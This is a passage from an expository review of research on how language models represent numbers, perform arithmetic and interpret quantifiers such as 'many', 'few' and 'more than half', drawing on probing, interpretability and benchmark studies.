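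A linear probe estimates a number by multiplying each entry of its vector by a fixed weight and adding the results. This works if the vectors move steadily in some direction as the number increases, but vectors arranged on a circle don't. On the circle of period 100, 0 and 99 are neighbours, so a weighted sum of the coordinates gives them almost the same value.

A weighted sum of many waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that, under certain conditions, the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves. A linear probe can therefore recover a number's approximate value but usually misses the exact one, which makes the vectors seem less precise than they are.

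Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe that assigns each number from 0 to 999 a fixed pattern of wave values. The probe learns to convert a model's vectors into these patterns, then picks the number whose pattern fits best. They applied it to models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have a single token for each of these numbers. The probe identified numbers it had not been trained on with nearly perfect accuracy in most models, and it consistently outperformed probes based on straight lines, logarithms or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero with random or shuffled vectors, so its success depended on information in the models' vectors.

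### Nearly the same code in different models

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the starting vectors for numbers in eight models from the same three families. Each model arranges its vector entries differently, so the vectors cannot be compared entry by entry. The researchers therefore measured how similar each pair of numbers was within a model, then checked whether the same pairs were similar in other models. Agreement between models was consistently higher for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens, although some Phi models matched the rest less well.

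They then split each model's number vectors into waves and ranked the waves by strength. The 63 strongest waves were the same in every model. The researchers chose 63 because it was the longest list on which all the models agreed, which makes the agreement slightly less impressive, but random tokens showed no comparable agreement at that length.

To test whether the code still appears in real sentences, Štefánik and colleagues collected about 700,000 passages, including recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematical problems. They trained an improved wave probe on the vectors inside six models and tested it on numbers it had not seen in training. Across layers and models, the two wave probes they compared were more than 80% accurate in nearly all cases and more than 90% in most. Accuracy was lowest mainly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on all layers but one could also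 read numbers from the layer left out, with close to 100% accuracy for middle layers.

Probes trained on ordinary passages also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on artificial prompts did poorly on ordinary passages. Results from artificial prompts such as "x + y =" may therefore not hold for numbers in ordinary text.

Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as broadly interchangeable. Their evidence supports this most directly within a single model, where one probe can read several layers. Across models, they showed that the number vectors relate to one another in similar ways and have the same main waves, but not that one model could use another's vectors without conversion.

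Kadlčík and colleagues found hardly any wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B's starting vectors for numbers, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A clear wave pattern in these vectors is therefore common but not necessary for accurate addition.

### Why text produces waves

Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for how models trained on text represent months and years. Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. January is then associated with February as strongly as July is with August. In a table of these associations, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Word2vec and similar methods compress tables of this kind, and the best way to do so is to describe the table with waves, starting with the slowest. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Years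 do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with smaller ripples.

The theory closely matched the vectors for months and years, both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in language models. The pattern survived the removal of all direct information about which months occur together, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still indicated the order of the months. Nearby words about related topics, which seemed to be of no use for learning "not", are the main source of order here.

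If numbers are less strongly associated the further apart they are, that explains the slow waves, which give size and order. It does not explain why waves of period 10 are especially strong, since it would make 27 more similar to 30 than to 37. Those waves probably come from the decimal system, because writers favour round numbers and so the frequency of numbers rises and falls in a regular pattern. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in text, before any model had learned from it.

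However, Fu and colleagues also proved that a strong wave of period 10 does not guarantee that the last digit is readable. Their proof uses a code with a single value for each number:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 27 and 37 get the values 7.002 and 7.003, while 28 gets 8.002. All numbers ending in 7 lie close together, so a simple classifier can recognise them. With A = 1 and B = 20, the values of 27, 28, 30 and 37 are 47, 48, 60 and 67. Numbers with other endings now lie between those ending in 7, so a classifier that can only cut the line into ten pieces does little better than guessing, even though the wave of period 10 is equally strong in both codes.

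To see what makes the last digit readable in practice, the researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They altered the text or limited how much of it the model could use at once. In the table, a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training condition | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 85.4 |
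| at most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| only two consecutive tokens visible together | 40.6 |
| each text's numbers replaced with a sequence from other texts | 28.8 |
| every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves appeared in every condition, but frequencies alone did not make the last digit readable. The model also needed information about which words and other numbers occurred near each number. Each number up to 999 was a single token, so the model could not have read the digit from the spelling, which makes this experiment much stronger evidence about distributions than the earlier ELMo results. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3, so even a method that uses only nearby words learned something about last digits.

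The code also reflects how people write numbers. In most of the larger published models that Fu and colleagues examined, a probe could recover a number's last digit almost perfectly but not its remainder after division by 7. Both are mathematical properties of the number, but decimal notation displays only the last digit. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was an exception, scoring 84.4 for the remainder.

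### From a readable number to a correct answer

These findings refute the claim that numerals are indistinguishable by distribution, at least for numbers up to 999. Each of these numbers has a distinct distribution in text, which reflects its order, approximate size and last digit. The findings don't show that a model can use this information, because a probe learns from examples labelled with the correct values, while the model itself may never extract them.

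In the smallest Llama 3 model, the wave probe gave the wrong value only for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these four numbers to fit the general pattern, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for additions involving them, and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplications. This suggests that the pattern affects calculation, although four numbers are a very small sample.

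Štefánik and colleagues intervened at a later stage of the computation, where a model represents the result. In cases that a model had got wrong, they moved its internal vectors towards the wave pattern of the correct answer. With the best of the layers and strengths they tried, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The method is not a practical way to improve a model, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it shows that later layers can turn the wave pattern into the right output.

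When Llama 3.2 3B got a multiplication wrong, a probe could still read the correct result in at least one layer 26.3% of the time. For wrong subtractions, the figure was 56.8%. These figures probably overstate how often the model had worked out the answer, because checking many layers gives the probe many chances to hit the right number.

Poor representations of the input numbers explain few errors in the Llama models. In Llama 3 8B, only 8.0% of wrong additions involved a number that the probe had decoded incorrectly. The share was 41.2% in OLMo 2 13B, but the probe also decoded more numbers incorrectly in the OLMo models, so more pairs would include such a number by chance. For example, if the probe got a fifth of all numbers wrong, 36% of random pairs would contain at least one of those numbers.

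Even if a probe can read a model's code for numerals perfectly, the model may not understand them as quantities. The same wave probe, trained on all but one of the months, could identify 11 of the 12 from a model's vectors, although months have an order and are not used to count things. The code gives a position in a sequence, and a model must also learn that 27 dogs are one more than 26. Ordinary text uses numbers for quantities, positions and labels, as in "Player number 23 took 2nd place by scoring 3 goals", an example from Woodin and Winter's *Numbers in context*. In their sample of 3,600 numbers, 83.4% stated a quantity, 11.8% a place in an order, and 4.8% only identified something. A model therefore has many examples of quantities to learn from, but it has to use the surrounding words to tell that the player's 23 is not a quantity.

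## Where arithmetic in language models succeeds and fails

Some language models can add two-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps, although they learned only by predicting text. They do far worse at multiplying long numbers this way. Whether a model calculates correctly depends on how it represents the numbers, how long they are, and whether it can write out its working or run a program.

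### Adding by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, taking each model's immediate answer. GPT-J, released in 2021, was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In all three models, a number's vector closely matched a combination of positions on circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight-line component that grows with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For 27 + 36, this gives:

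| Circle | 27 | 36 | Total | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| period 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | the remainder after division by 5 is 3 |
| period 10 | 252° | 216° | 468°, or 108° | the last digit is 3 |
| period 100 | 97.2° | 129.6° | 226.8° | the sum is about 63 |

A slightly inaccurate reading of the period-100 circle might give any number from 61 to 65, but only 63 ends in 3. The method needs no carrying, even though 7 + 6 is more than 10, because each circle adds the whole numbers rather than their separate digits. For sums above 99, the model also needs the straight-line component, because 121 and 21 have the same position on all four circles.

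In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers being added to the last token of the prompt. Feed-forward components in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a prompt with the wrong first number. They replaced that number's vector with one calculated from the helix formula for the right number. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own vector for the right number. A polynomial formula with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

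This is strong evidence that the helix carries the information used for addition. How the model performs the rotation is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate the computation. On the circle of period 10, this identity gives (−0.309 × −0.809) − (−0.951 × −0.588) = −0.309, which is the cosine of 108°. The helix explained other operations less well. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the correct logit by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the model's own vector.

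Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size of a sum separately. One internal feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely, so it can help with both 36 + 59 and 16 + 29. This looks more like a memorised table of single-digit sums than a rotation, but both methods get the last digit right whatever the other digits are.

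### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that each does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a single method. When Llama 3 8B reads "226 − 68 =", for instance, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number.

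Each rule gives the right answer only a small advantage, but together they can single it out. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165. Many numbers satisfy one or two of these rules, but only 158 satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the layers that produce the answer were enough for the model to answer correctly. They matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems, so the neurons help solve the problems that their patterns describe.

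The rules also help to explain errors. When the model got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got one right, even though more neurons matched on average.

The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 3 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J followed waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these neurons' inputs with values from fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

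The accounts differ mainly on whether the model represents the sum before it chooses an answer. For small additions in GPT-J, the evidence suggests that it does, because inserting the helix of the correct sum at the last token moves the model towards the correct answer. But inserting the helix had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the heuristics account also covers subtraction, multiplication and division. A model may well combine several methods.

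### Splitting numbers into tokens

Both studies used numbers that fit into a single token. Llama 3 splits numbers above 999 into several tokens. Splitting from the left in groups of three turns 1234 into "123" and "4", and 12345 into "123" and "45". The token "123" then stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, and the model has to use the rest of the number to determine which value applies.

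*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of splitting numbers into tokens in different ways by training small models that differed only in how they represented numbers. A model with up to three digits per token got 29.0% of multiplications exactly right, while a model with one digit per token got 78.4%. The difference for addition was only about 4 percentage points.

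This is good evidence that tokenisation matters, but the gain may come from extra computation as well as from clearer access to the digits. A model runs through all its layers once for each token it writes. The model with single-digit tokens used about 18 tokens to write the answer to a multiplication, and the other model used about 10.

### Carrying from right to left

Carries move from right to left, but language models normally write the leftmost digit first, which can depend on a carry that starts at the other end:

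- 4,444 + 5,555 = 9,999
- 4,444 + 5,556 = 10,000

When an addition involves a long chain of carries, changing the last digit of the second number can change every digit of the answer, so the model has to work out the whole chain before it writes anything. Long chains are rare. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits in it add up to 9, which happens in one of ten random pairs. Three such columns in a row occur about once in 1,000 cases, so a model can do well on most sums without learning to handle long chains.

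Transformers can nevertheless learn to carry. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small one to add six-digit numbers accurately and then worked out how it did so. They copied its addition components into a new model, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The new model used the copied components for both operations. Another remedy is to have a model write its answer backwards, starting with the units, so that it computes each carry before writing the digit that depends on it.

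### Multiplying long numbers in one pass

Multiplication combines many more pairs of digits than addition does. In 27 × 36, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. The tens column is (2 × 6) + (7 × 3) + 4 = 37, so the next digit is 7 and 3 carries over. The hundreds column is (2 × 3) + 3 = 9, so the answer is 972. This takes four products of digits, but multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225, followed by a long series of carries. A model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to do this before it writes the first token.

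Number circles help little with multiplication. A model can add two numbers by combining each circle of one with the matching circle of the other, but Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication needs information from several circles at once. They conclude that a network using circles has to convert them into digits, multiply the digits and convert the result back. Their argument that no shortcut exists is less conclusive than the proof because they examine only two possible routes, but it is consistent with the helix's weaker performance outside addition.

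A limited number of layers does not by itself prevent a model from doing long multiplication. One of Kreitner and colleagues' models, with six layers, got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right after they changed how it represented numbers. Many operands in the test were long, with up to about 15 significant digits.

### Longer and rarer numbers

Some models fail when numbers are longer than those they trained on. To add two numbers, a model has to match digits with the same place value, such as the two hundreds digits. If each digit is one token, matching digits are about 20 tokens apart when the numbers have 20 digits and about 100 apart when they have 100. A model trained only on the shorter sums has never had to match digits that far apart.

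*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) surveys this problem and possible solutions. In one solution, McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in its number, so that digits in the same place have the same label however far apart they are. With these labels and layers that each model could apply repeatedly, models trained on 20-digit arithmetic could handle 100-digit numbers.

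Ni's survey also distinguishes representing a number's value correctly, such as treating 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal, from executing a procedure correctly, such as carrying in the right places. Ni tested three model families on both abilities using Number Cookbook, a collection of basic number tasks. Ni tested Gemini 3 twice, with minimal and with high reasoning.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
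|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

All four models did better on representation than on procedures, by an average of about 19 points for shorter numbers and 27 for longer ones. On longer numbers, more reasoning raised Gemini's score by 28.7 points for procedures and 9.3 for representation, which is consistent with written steps mainly helping a model carry out a calculation.

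The two abilities are harder to separate than these figures suggest. Ni counts converting a fraction to a decimal as representation, although converting 3/7 requires long division. Ni also describes the longer numbers as outside the range of the models' training, which is hard to establish for commercial models whose training data is secret. Some scores on other tests in the survey look odd. Claude Opus 4.6 got 75.7% on a set of school word problems but 85.5% on a version with an added clause, which should be harder. The format of the answers may therefore have affected some results.

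Accuracy can depend on how often a number occurs in text as well as on its length. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-J and two smaller models did better on numbers that were common in their training text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. A general procedure for arithmetic would not depend on frequency. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with and could explain part of the gap. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

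### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.9

Language models are known to mistakenly judge 9.11 larger than 9.9. Ni attributes this to tokenisation, which often splits the numbers into "9", ".", "11" and "9", ".", "9". The model may then judge 9.11 larger because 11 is larger than 9. If each digit were its own token, the model could compare the first decimal digits, 1 and 9, directly.

Models may also rank 9.11 above 9.9 because ordinary text includes software versions and numbered sections, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. That order is correct for those uses but not for decimals. Numerals normally mean the same thing in every topic, but the correct reading of 9.11 and 9.9 depends on the topic.

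Kreitner and colleagues' results suggest that comparing numbers is no longer a general weakness. They asked models from 2025 for the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, many close in value. Seven models that answered with little or no written reasoning scored between 95.8% and 100%. The two that scored 100%, both from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, were the only ones with single-digit tokens. That fits Ni's explanation, although the models differ in many other ways.

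### Giving each number a single token

One way to avoid any trouble that splitting numbers causes is to give each number a single token and put its value into that token's vector. Kreitner and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. xVal multiplies a shared vector by the number's value, and FoNE represents the number as points on circles. BitTokens, their own method, uses the 64 binary digits that computers commonly use to store a number.

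These binary digits record a sign, a power of 2 and a number to multiply it by. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2² and 10 is 1.25 × 2³. Multiplying 6 by 10 means adding the exponents and multiplying the other parts, which gives 1.875 × 2⁵ = 60. The table shows how often small models with 117 million parameters gave exactly the right answer.

| Representation | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
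| one digit per token | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

FoNE did much better at addition than at multiplication, as the mathematics of circles predicts. xVal cannot store values precisely enough for exact answers.

BitTokens did well partly because Kreitner and colleagues generated 30 million training examples of each task and introduced harder multiplications and divisions gradually. Without this gradual introduction, multiplication accuracy, measured roughly as the share of an answer's digits that were right before the first error, fell from 99.1% to 38.5%. A good representation made the procedure learnable, but the model still needed suitable examples to learn it.

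Representing a number as a single token can also be a disadvantage when a calculation has several steps. Models trained only to calculate the mean of a list got 96.5% of digits right before the first error with one digit per token, but only 53.4% with BitTokens. A model that writes its answer digit by digit can calculate between digits, whereas a single-token answer has to be complete after one pass.

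The benefit has been smaller in a larger, already trained model. Jeon and Hwang (2026), in *ANI*, added FoNE to Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They also added a gate that supplies numerical information for quantities, such as a capacity of 10, but not for labels, such as "Room 505". Accuracy on MATH, a set of math problems, rose from 49.3% to 58.8%. Further training without the new representation reached 55.2%, so the method itself added only about 3.6 points. xVal, which has no such gate, reached 58.3%.

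### Immediate answers, written reasoning and calculators

Kreitner and colleagues also tested eight large models from 2025 on numbers with up to about 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use calculators or other tools, but could not check whether the commercial ones complied. The table shows how often four of the models were exactly right and how many tokens they generated per multiplication.

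| Model | Written reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 8,749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% | 11,901 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | none | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 6,921 |
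| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | maximal | 92.0% | 64.2% | 47.0% | 5,789 |

The problems included short numbers as well as long ones, so GPT-5 probably got far fewer than 14.2% of the longest multiplications right without reasoning. Under the same conditions, it got an average of 30.9% of the digits right before its first error. Excluding exact answers, this is about the first three of 15 digits. Its wrong answers were therefore good estimates of the result's size, but the model could not work out the remaining digits.

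Written reasoning raised GPT-5's multiplication accuracy from poor to almost perfect, but it took thousands of tokens per calculation. In Ni's test, Gemini 3, a newer model, used about 21 times as many tokens with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. Its accuracy on shorter numbers was about 6 points lower with high reasoning, so extra steps can also introduce mistakes.

Advanced scientific calculations usually involve tools. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. When it could search the web and write and run programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but closer checking showed that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

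Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. But it could run programs with or without search, so neither score shows how well it calculates by itself. It generated an average of about 18,400 tokens per problem, only about twice as many as GPT-5 used for one multiplication. Heavy tool use is common in such work. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), another test of physics research, Astra used tools an average of 194 times per task at its highest setting.

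Tools cannot explain the whole result, because weaker models also had web search and programs. With them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Astra solved it, but GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that exact arithmetic cannot correct. A program can do the carrying and long multiplication, but the choice of calculation has to come from the model's training.

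## How models interpret "many" and "more than half"

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models match people better on "more than half" and "less than half" than on "many" and "few". "More than half" has an exact meaning. If 234 of 500 balls are yellow, it is false that more than half are yellow, because half of 500 is 250. Whether many are yellow is harder to say, because "many" has no fixed cut-off, and what counts as many depends on the subject and on what people expect. Linguists have generally thought that distributional methods suit graded meanings and formal logic suits exact ones. The study tested the prediction that follows from this view, which is that language models should match people better on "many" and "few" if they are distributional models, and its results contradicted it.

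### Where "no" turns into "yes"

A typical question was "There are 500 balls. 234 of them are yellow. Are many balls yellow?" The researchers wrote 1,000 such questions for each of the four expressions, using ten kinds of object and totals from 10 to 1,000. They recruited 400 people, 100 for each expression, and excluded 38 who failed a check question, such as whether all the balloons are yellow when 99 of 100 are.

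From the answers, they inferred a threshold for each expression. For "many", this is the lowest share of yellow objects at which most answers are "yes". Here is an example with invented answers for 500 balls:

| Yellow balls | Share of the total | "Yes" to "many" |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 33.4% | 20% |
| 215 | 43.0% | 40% |
| 227 | 45.4% | 60% |
| 274 | 54.8% | 85% |

The threshold is 45.4%. For "few" and "less than half", it is the point where most answers switch from "yes" to "no". People's actual thresholds, averaged over all the totals, were:

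| Expression | Threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| more than half | 54.7% | 3.4 points |
| less than half | 44.6% | 6.7 points |
| many | 44.4% | 12.3 points |
| few | 39.5% | 11.8 points |

Someone who never made a mistake would have an average threshold of about 54.4%, because the questions skipped many numbers. With 500 balls, for example, there were no questions between 234 and 274. The 54.7% therefore does not mean that people misjudged what half is.

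The researchers put the same questions to 15 models. Six were open models with only pretraining, six were instruction-trained versions of those, and three were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as each model's first token, so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering.

### Closer on the exact expressions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how far each model's threshold was from people's, and report that models were closer to people on the exact expressions than on the vague ones. The exception was the small pretrained models, which were about as far from people as a model that gave the same answer to every question. Models also had more trouble with the negative expressions, "few" and "less than half", than with the positive ones. People find negative quantifiers harder too, an effect that *Negative polarity in quantifiers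 evokes greater activation in language-related regions* describes as robust.

The paper's table of average distances from people, in percentage points, does not fit this account very well:

| Models | Many | More than half | Few | Less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained only | 21.0 | 31.3 | 16.3 | 34.1 |
| instruction-trained | 16.1 | 30.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT | 15.7 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 |

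Only the GPT row supports the conclusion. As printed, the other two rows would confirm the original prediction for 12 of the 15 models. The most likely explanation is that the two middle figures in each of those rows were swapped by mistake. If so, the instruction-trained models would be off by 16.1 points on "many", 10.4 on "more than half", 30.9 on "few" and 20.9 on "less than half", which matches both reported findings. The paper also lists a question about "less than half" among its five wordings for "many", which is probably another misprint. The GPT figures are therefore the safest to rely on.

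The models' thresholds for "many" also tended to fall as the total rose. The trend was statistically significant in 11 of the 15 models, compared with two for "more than half". GPT-4's threshold for "many" was roughly 20 points lower for the largest totals than for the smallest. People's thresholds showed no significant trend, although their estimated slope was not much flatter than that of some models.

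Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have applied a fixed threshold for "many". If the threshold is 100 things, that is half of 200 but only a tenth of 1,000. Semanticists recognise this as a normal use of "many". They call it cardinal, and distinguish it from the proportional use that the experiment was meant to elicit. *How many manys?* argues that a single threshold could explain both uses if it applies to what people expect in the context rather than to the raw number. Some of the distance on "many" may therefore reflect a different reading of the question rather than a failure to learn the word.

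### Why the exact questions may have been easier

The question supplies both numbers, so a model can interpret "more than half" by comparing 234 with 250. To interpret "many", it also needs a cut-off that isn't in the question. The researchers chose "more than half" instead of "all" because "all" only requires checking whether two numbers are equal, but "many" still requires extra information that "more than half" doesn't.

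Ordinary text may also contain better evidence about the meaning of exact expressions like "more than half" than of vague ones like "many". A journalist might write that 52% of voters, "more than half", support a policy, whereas "many voters" usually appears in place of a figure. If so, a model could learn the exact meaning from word distributions more easily than the vague one, though this is speculative.

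How much people disagree about "many" also matters, because a model can be very close to people only if they are close to one another. The GPT models were 15.7 points from people on "many", or about 1.3 times the standard deviation of people's thresholds. On "more than half" they were 6.7 points away, or about twice the standard deviation. Relative to the standard deviation, the models were closer to people on "many", which reverses the headline result for the two positive expressions.

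Neither measure is ideal, because the standard deviation mixes several things. Haaf, Szymanik and Sarafoglou use a statistical model that separates a person's threshold for words such as "most" and "few" from the vagueness around that threshold and from random errors in answering. Applying it to both people and language models would give a fairer comparison.

The mathematics in post-training could have helped most with the exact questions. The instruction-trained models were closer to people than the pretrained ones in every column of the table, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of mathematics.

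### Few squirrels gather nails

Earlier work had already found that language models have trouble with "few". In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) gave 22 models the beginnings of sentences such as "Most squirrels gather ..." and "Few squirrels gather ...". They counted a model as correct if it gave "nuts" a higher probability than "nails" after "most", and the reverse after "few". They used 960 sentences, in 120 sets of eight, and some had similar expressions such as "often" and "rarely".

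| Model | Correct after "most" type | Correct after "few" type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 85.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 94.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 91.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OPT, 125 million | 86.7% | 12.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.7% | 3.3% |

Larger models did worse after "few", as they did on several tests of "not" from the same period. The two scores in each row add up to about 100%, as we would expect if the quantifier almost never changed which word the model ranked higher. People's brain responses show a similar pattern. In the 2010 study that supplied the sentences, these responses indicated that "crops" fitted better than "worms" after "few farmers grow", even though people who had time to think judged the sentence with "crops" less plausible.

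"Few farmers grow crops" can be the start of a sensible sentence, such as "few farmers grow crops in the winter", which might explain the models' poor results. Michaelov and Bergen therefore repeated the test with a full stop after the last word. The largest GPT-3 model still got only 6.7% right.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same probabilities and argued that the test does not measure understanding of quantifiers at all. When Gupta removed the quantifiers and compared the two words after phrases like "Postmen carry ...", the graphs looked almost identical. These invented probabilities show how that can happen:

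| | mail | oil |
|---|---|---|
| Most postmen carry ... | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Few postmen carry ... | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

The original test compares the two words within a row, so it marks the model wrong on "few". But "few" halved the probability of "mail" and tripled that of "oil", both changes in the right direction. Gupta's first test compares the two rows for the same word. Larger models did better on it, but the best result, from the largest GPT-3 model, was only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

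In a second test, Gupta compared each quantifier with no quantifier. Larger models did better with "few" and worse with "most". The result for "most" is weak evidence, because the sentence without a quantifier, "Postmen carry mail", is a generic, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions, like "Ravens are black" in *Generics are not quantificational* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues). Such a sentence already favours "mail", so adding "most" need not make the word any likelier. It might even make it less likely, since hardly anyone needs to be told that most postmen carry mail.

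Gupta's criticism of the original measure is convincing, but the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Michaelov and Bergen had themselves suggested that larger models were becoming more sensitive to what is typical while remaining insensitive to quantifiers. Neither study tested a model larger than GPT-3, so the decline might have reversed at larger sizes, as it did on some other tasks.

### Newer models and pictures

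More recent tests have mostly used pictures, so the model has to judge the quantity itself. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how well sentences such as "There are many horses in the image" described 1,089 photographs. Some models' scores, like people's ratings, rose for "many" and fell for "few" as the number of objects increased. In the model that matched people best, probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few". Two of the five models hardly distinguished between the quantifiers. The similarity to people disappeared when the researchers asked for a description of the image instead of the amount, so a result from a single way of asking is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

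*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models and 240 people in six languages. Each picture contained 100 black squares and white circles in varying proportions. Participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, then estimated their share. The estimate makes it possible to distinguish misunderstanding "most" from misjudging the proportion of squares.

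The two models trained to reason at length, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated the shares much more accurately than the other three. As the share grew, they also generally used the quantifiers in the same order as people, from "a few" up to "most". GPT-4o, which lacks this training, used "most" for almost any share, including many below half.

Even the reasoning models used the words differently from people. People most often chose "most" when they estimated that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares, while the reasoning models most often chose it between 51% and 70%. Half of people's uses of "many" fell between 40% and 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for these models. Montero and colleagues also compared how the choice of each word changed with the estimated share. They found no significant difference between the reasoning models and people for "most" in four of the six languages, and for "many"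 only in Catalan.

Montero and colleagues suggest that these problems come from learning from word distributions, and they cite Abrusán and colleagues' argument about topic-independent words. Their results for the reasoning models suggest otherwise. "Most" is literally true of 55% of the objects, so these models largely respected its logical meaning. They lacked people's habit of saving the word for larger majorities, but distributional methods should be good at learning such habits. This agrees with the main finding of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, although the reasoning models' extra training makes it hard to credit their success to text alone.

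### Do language models count as distributional models?

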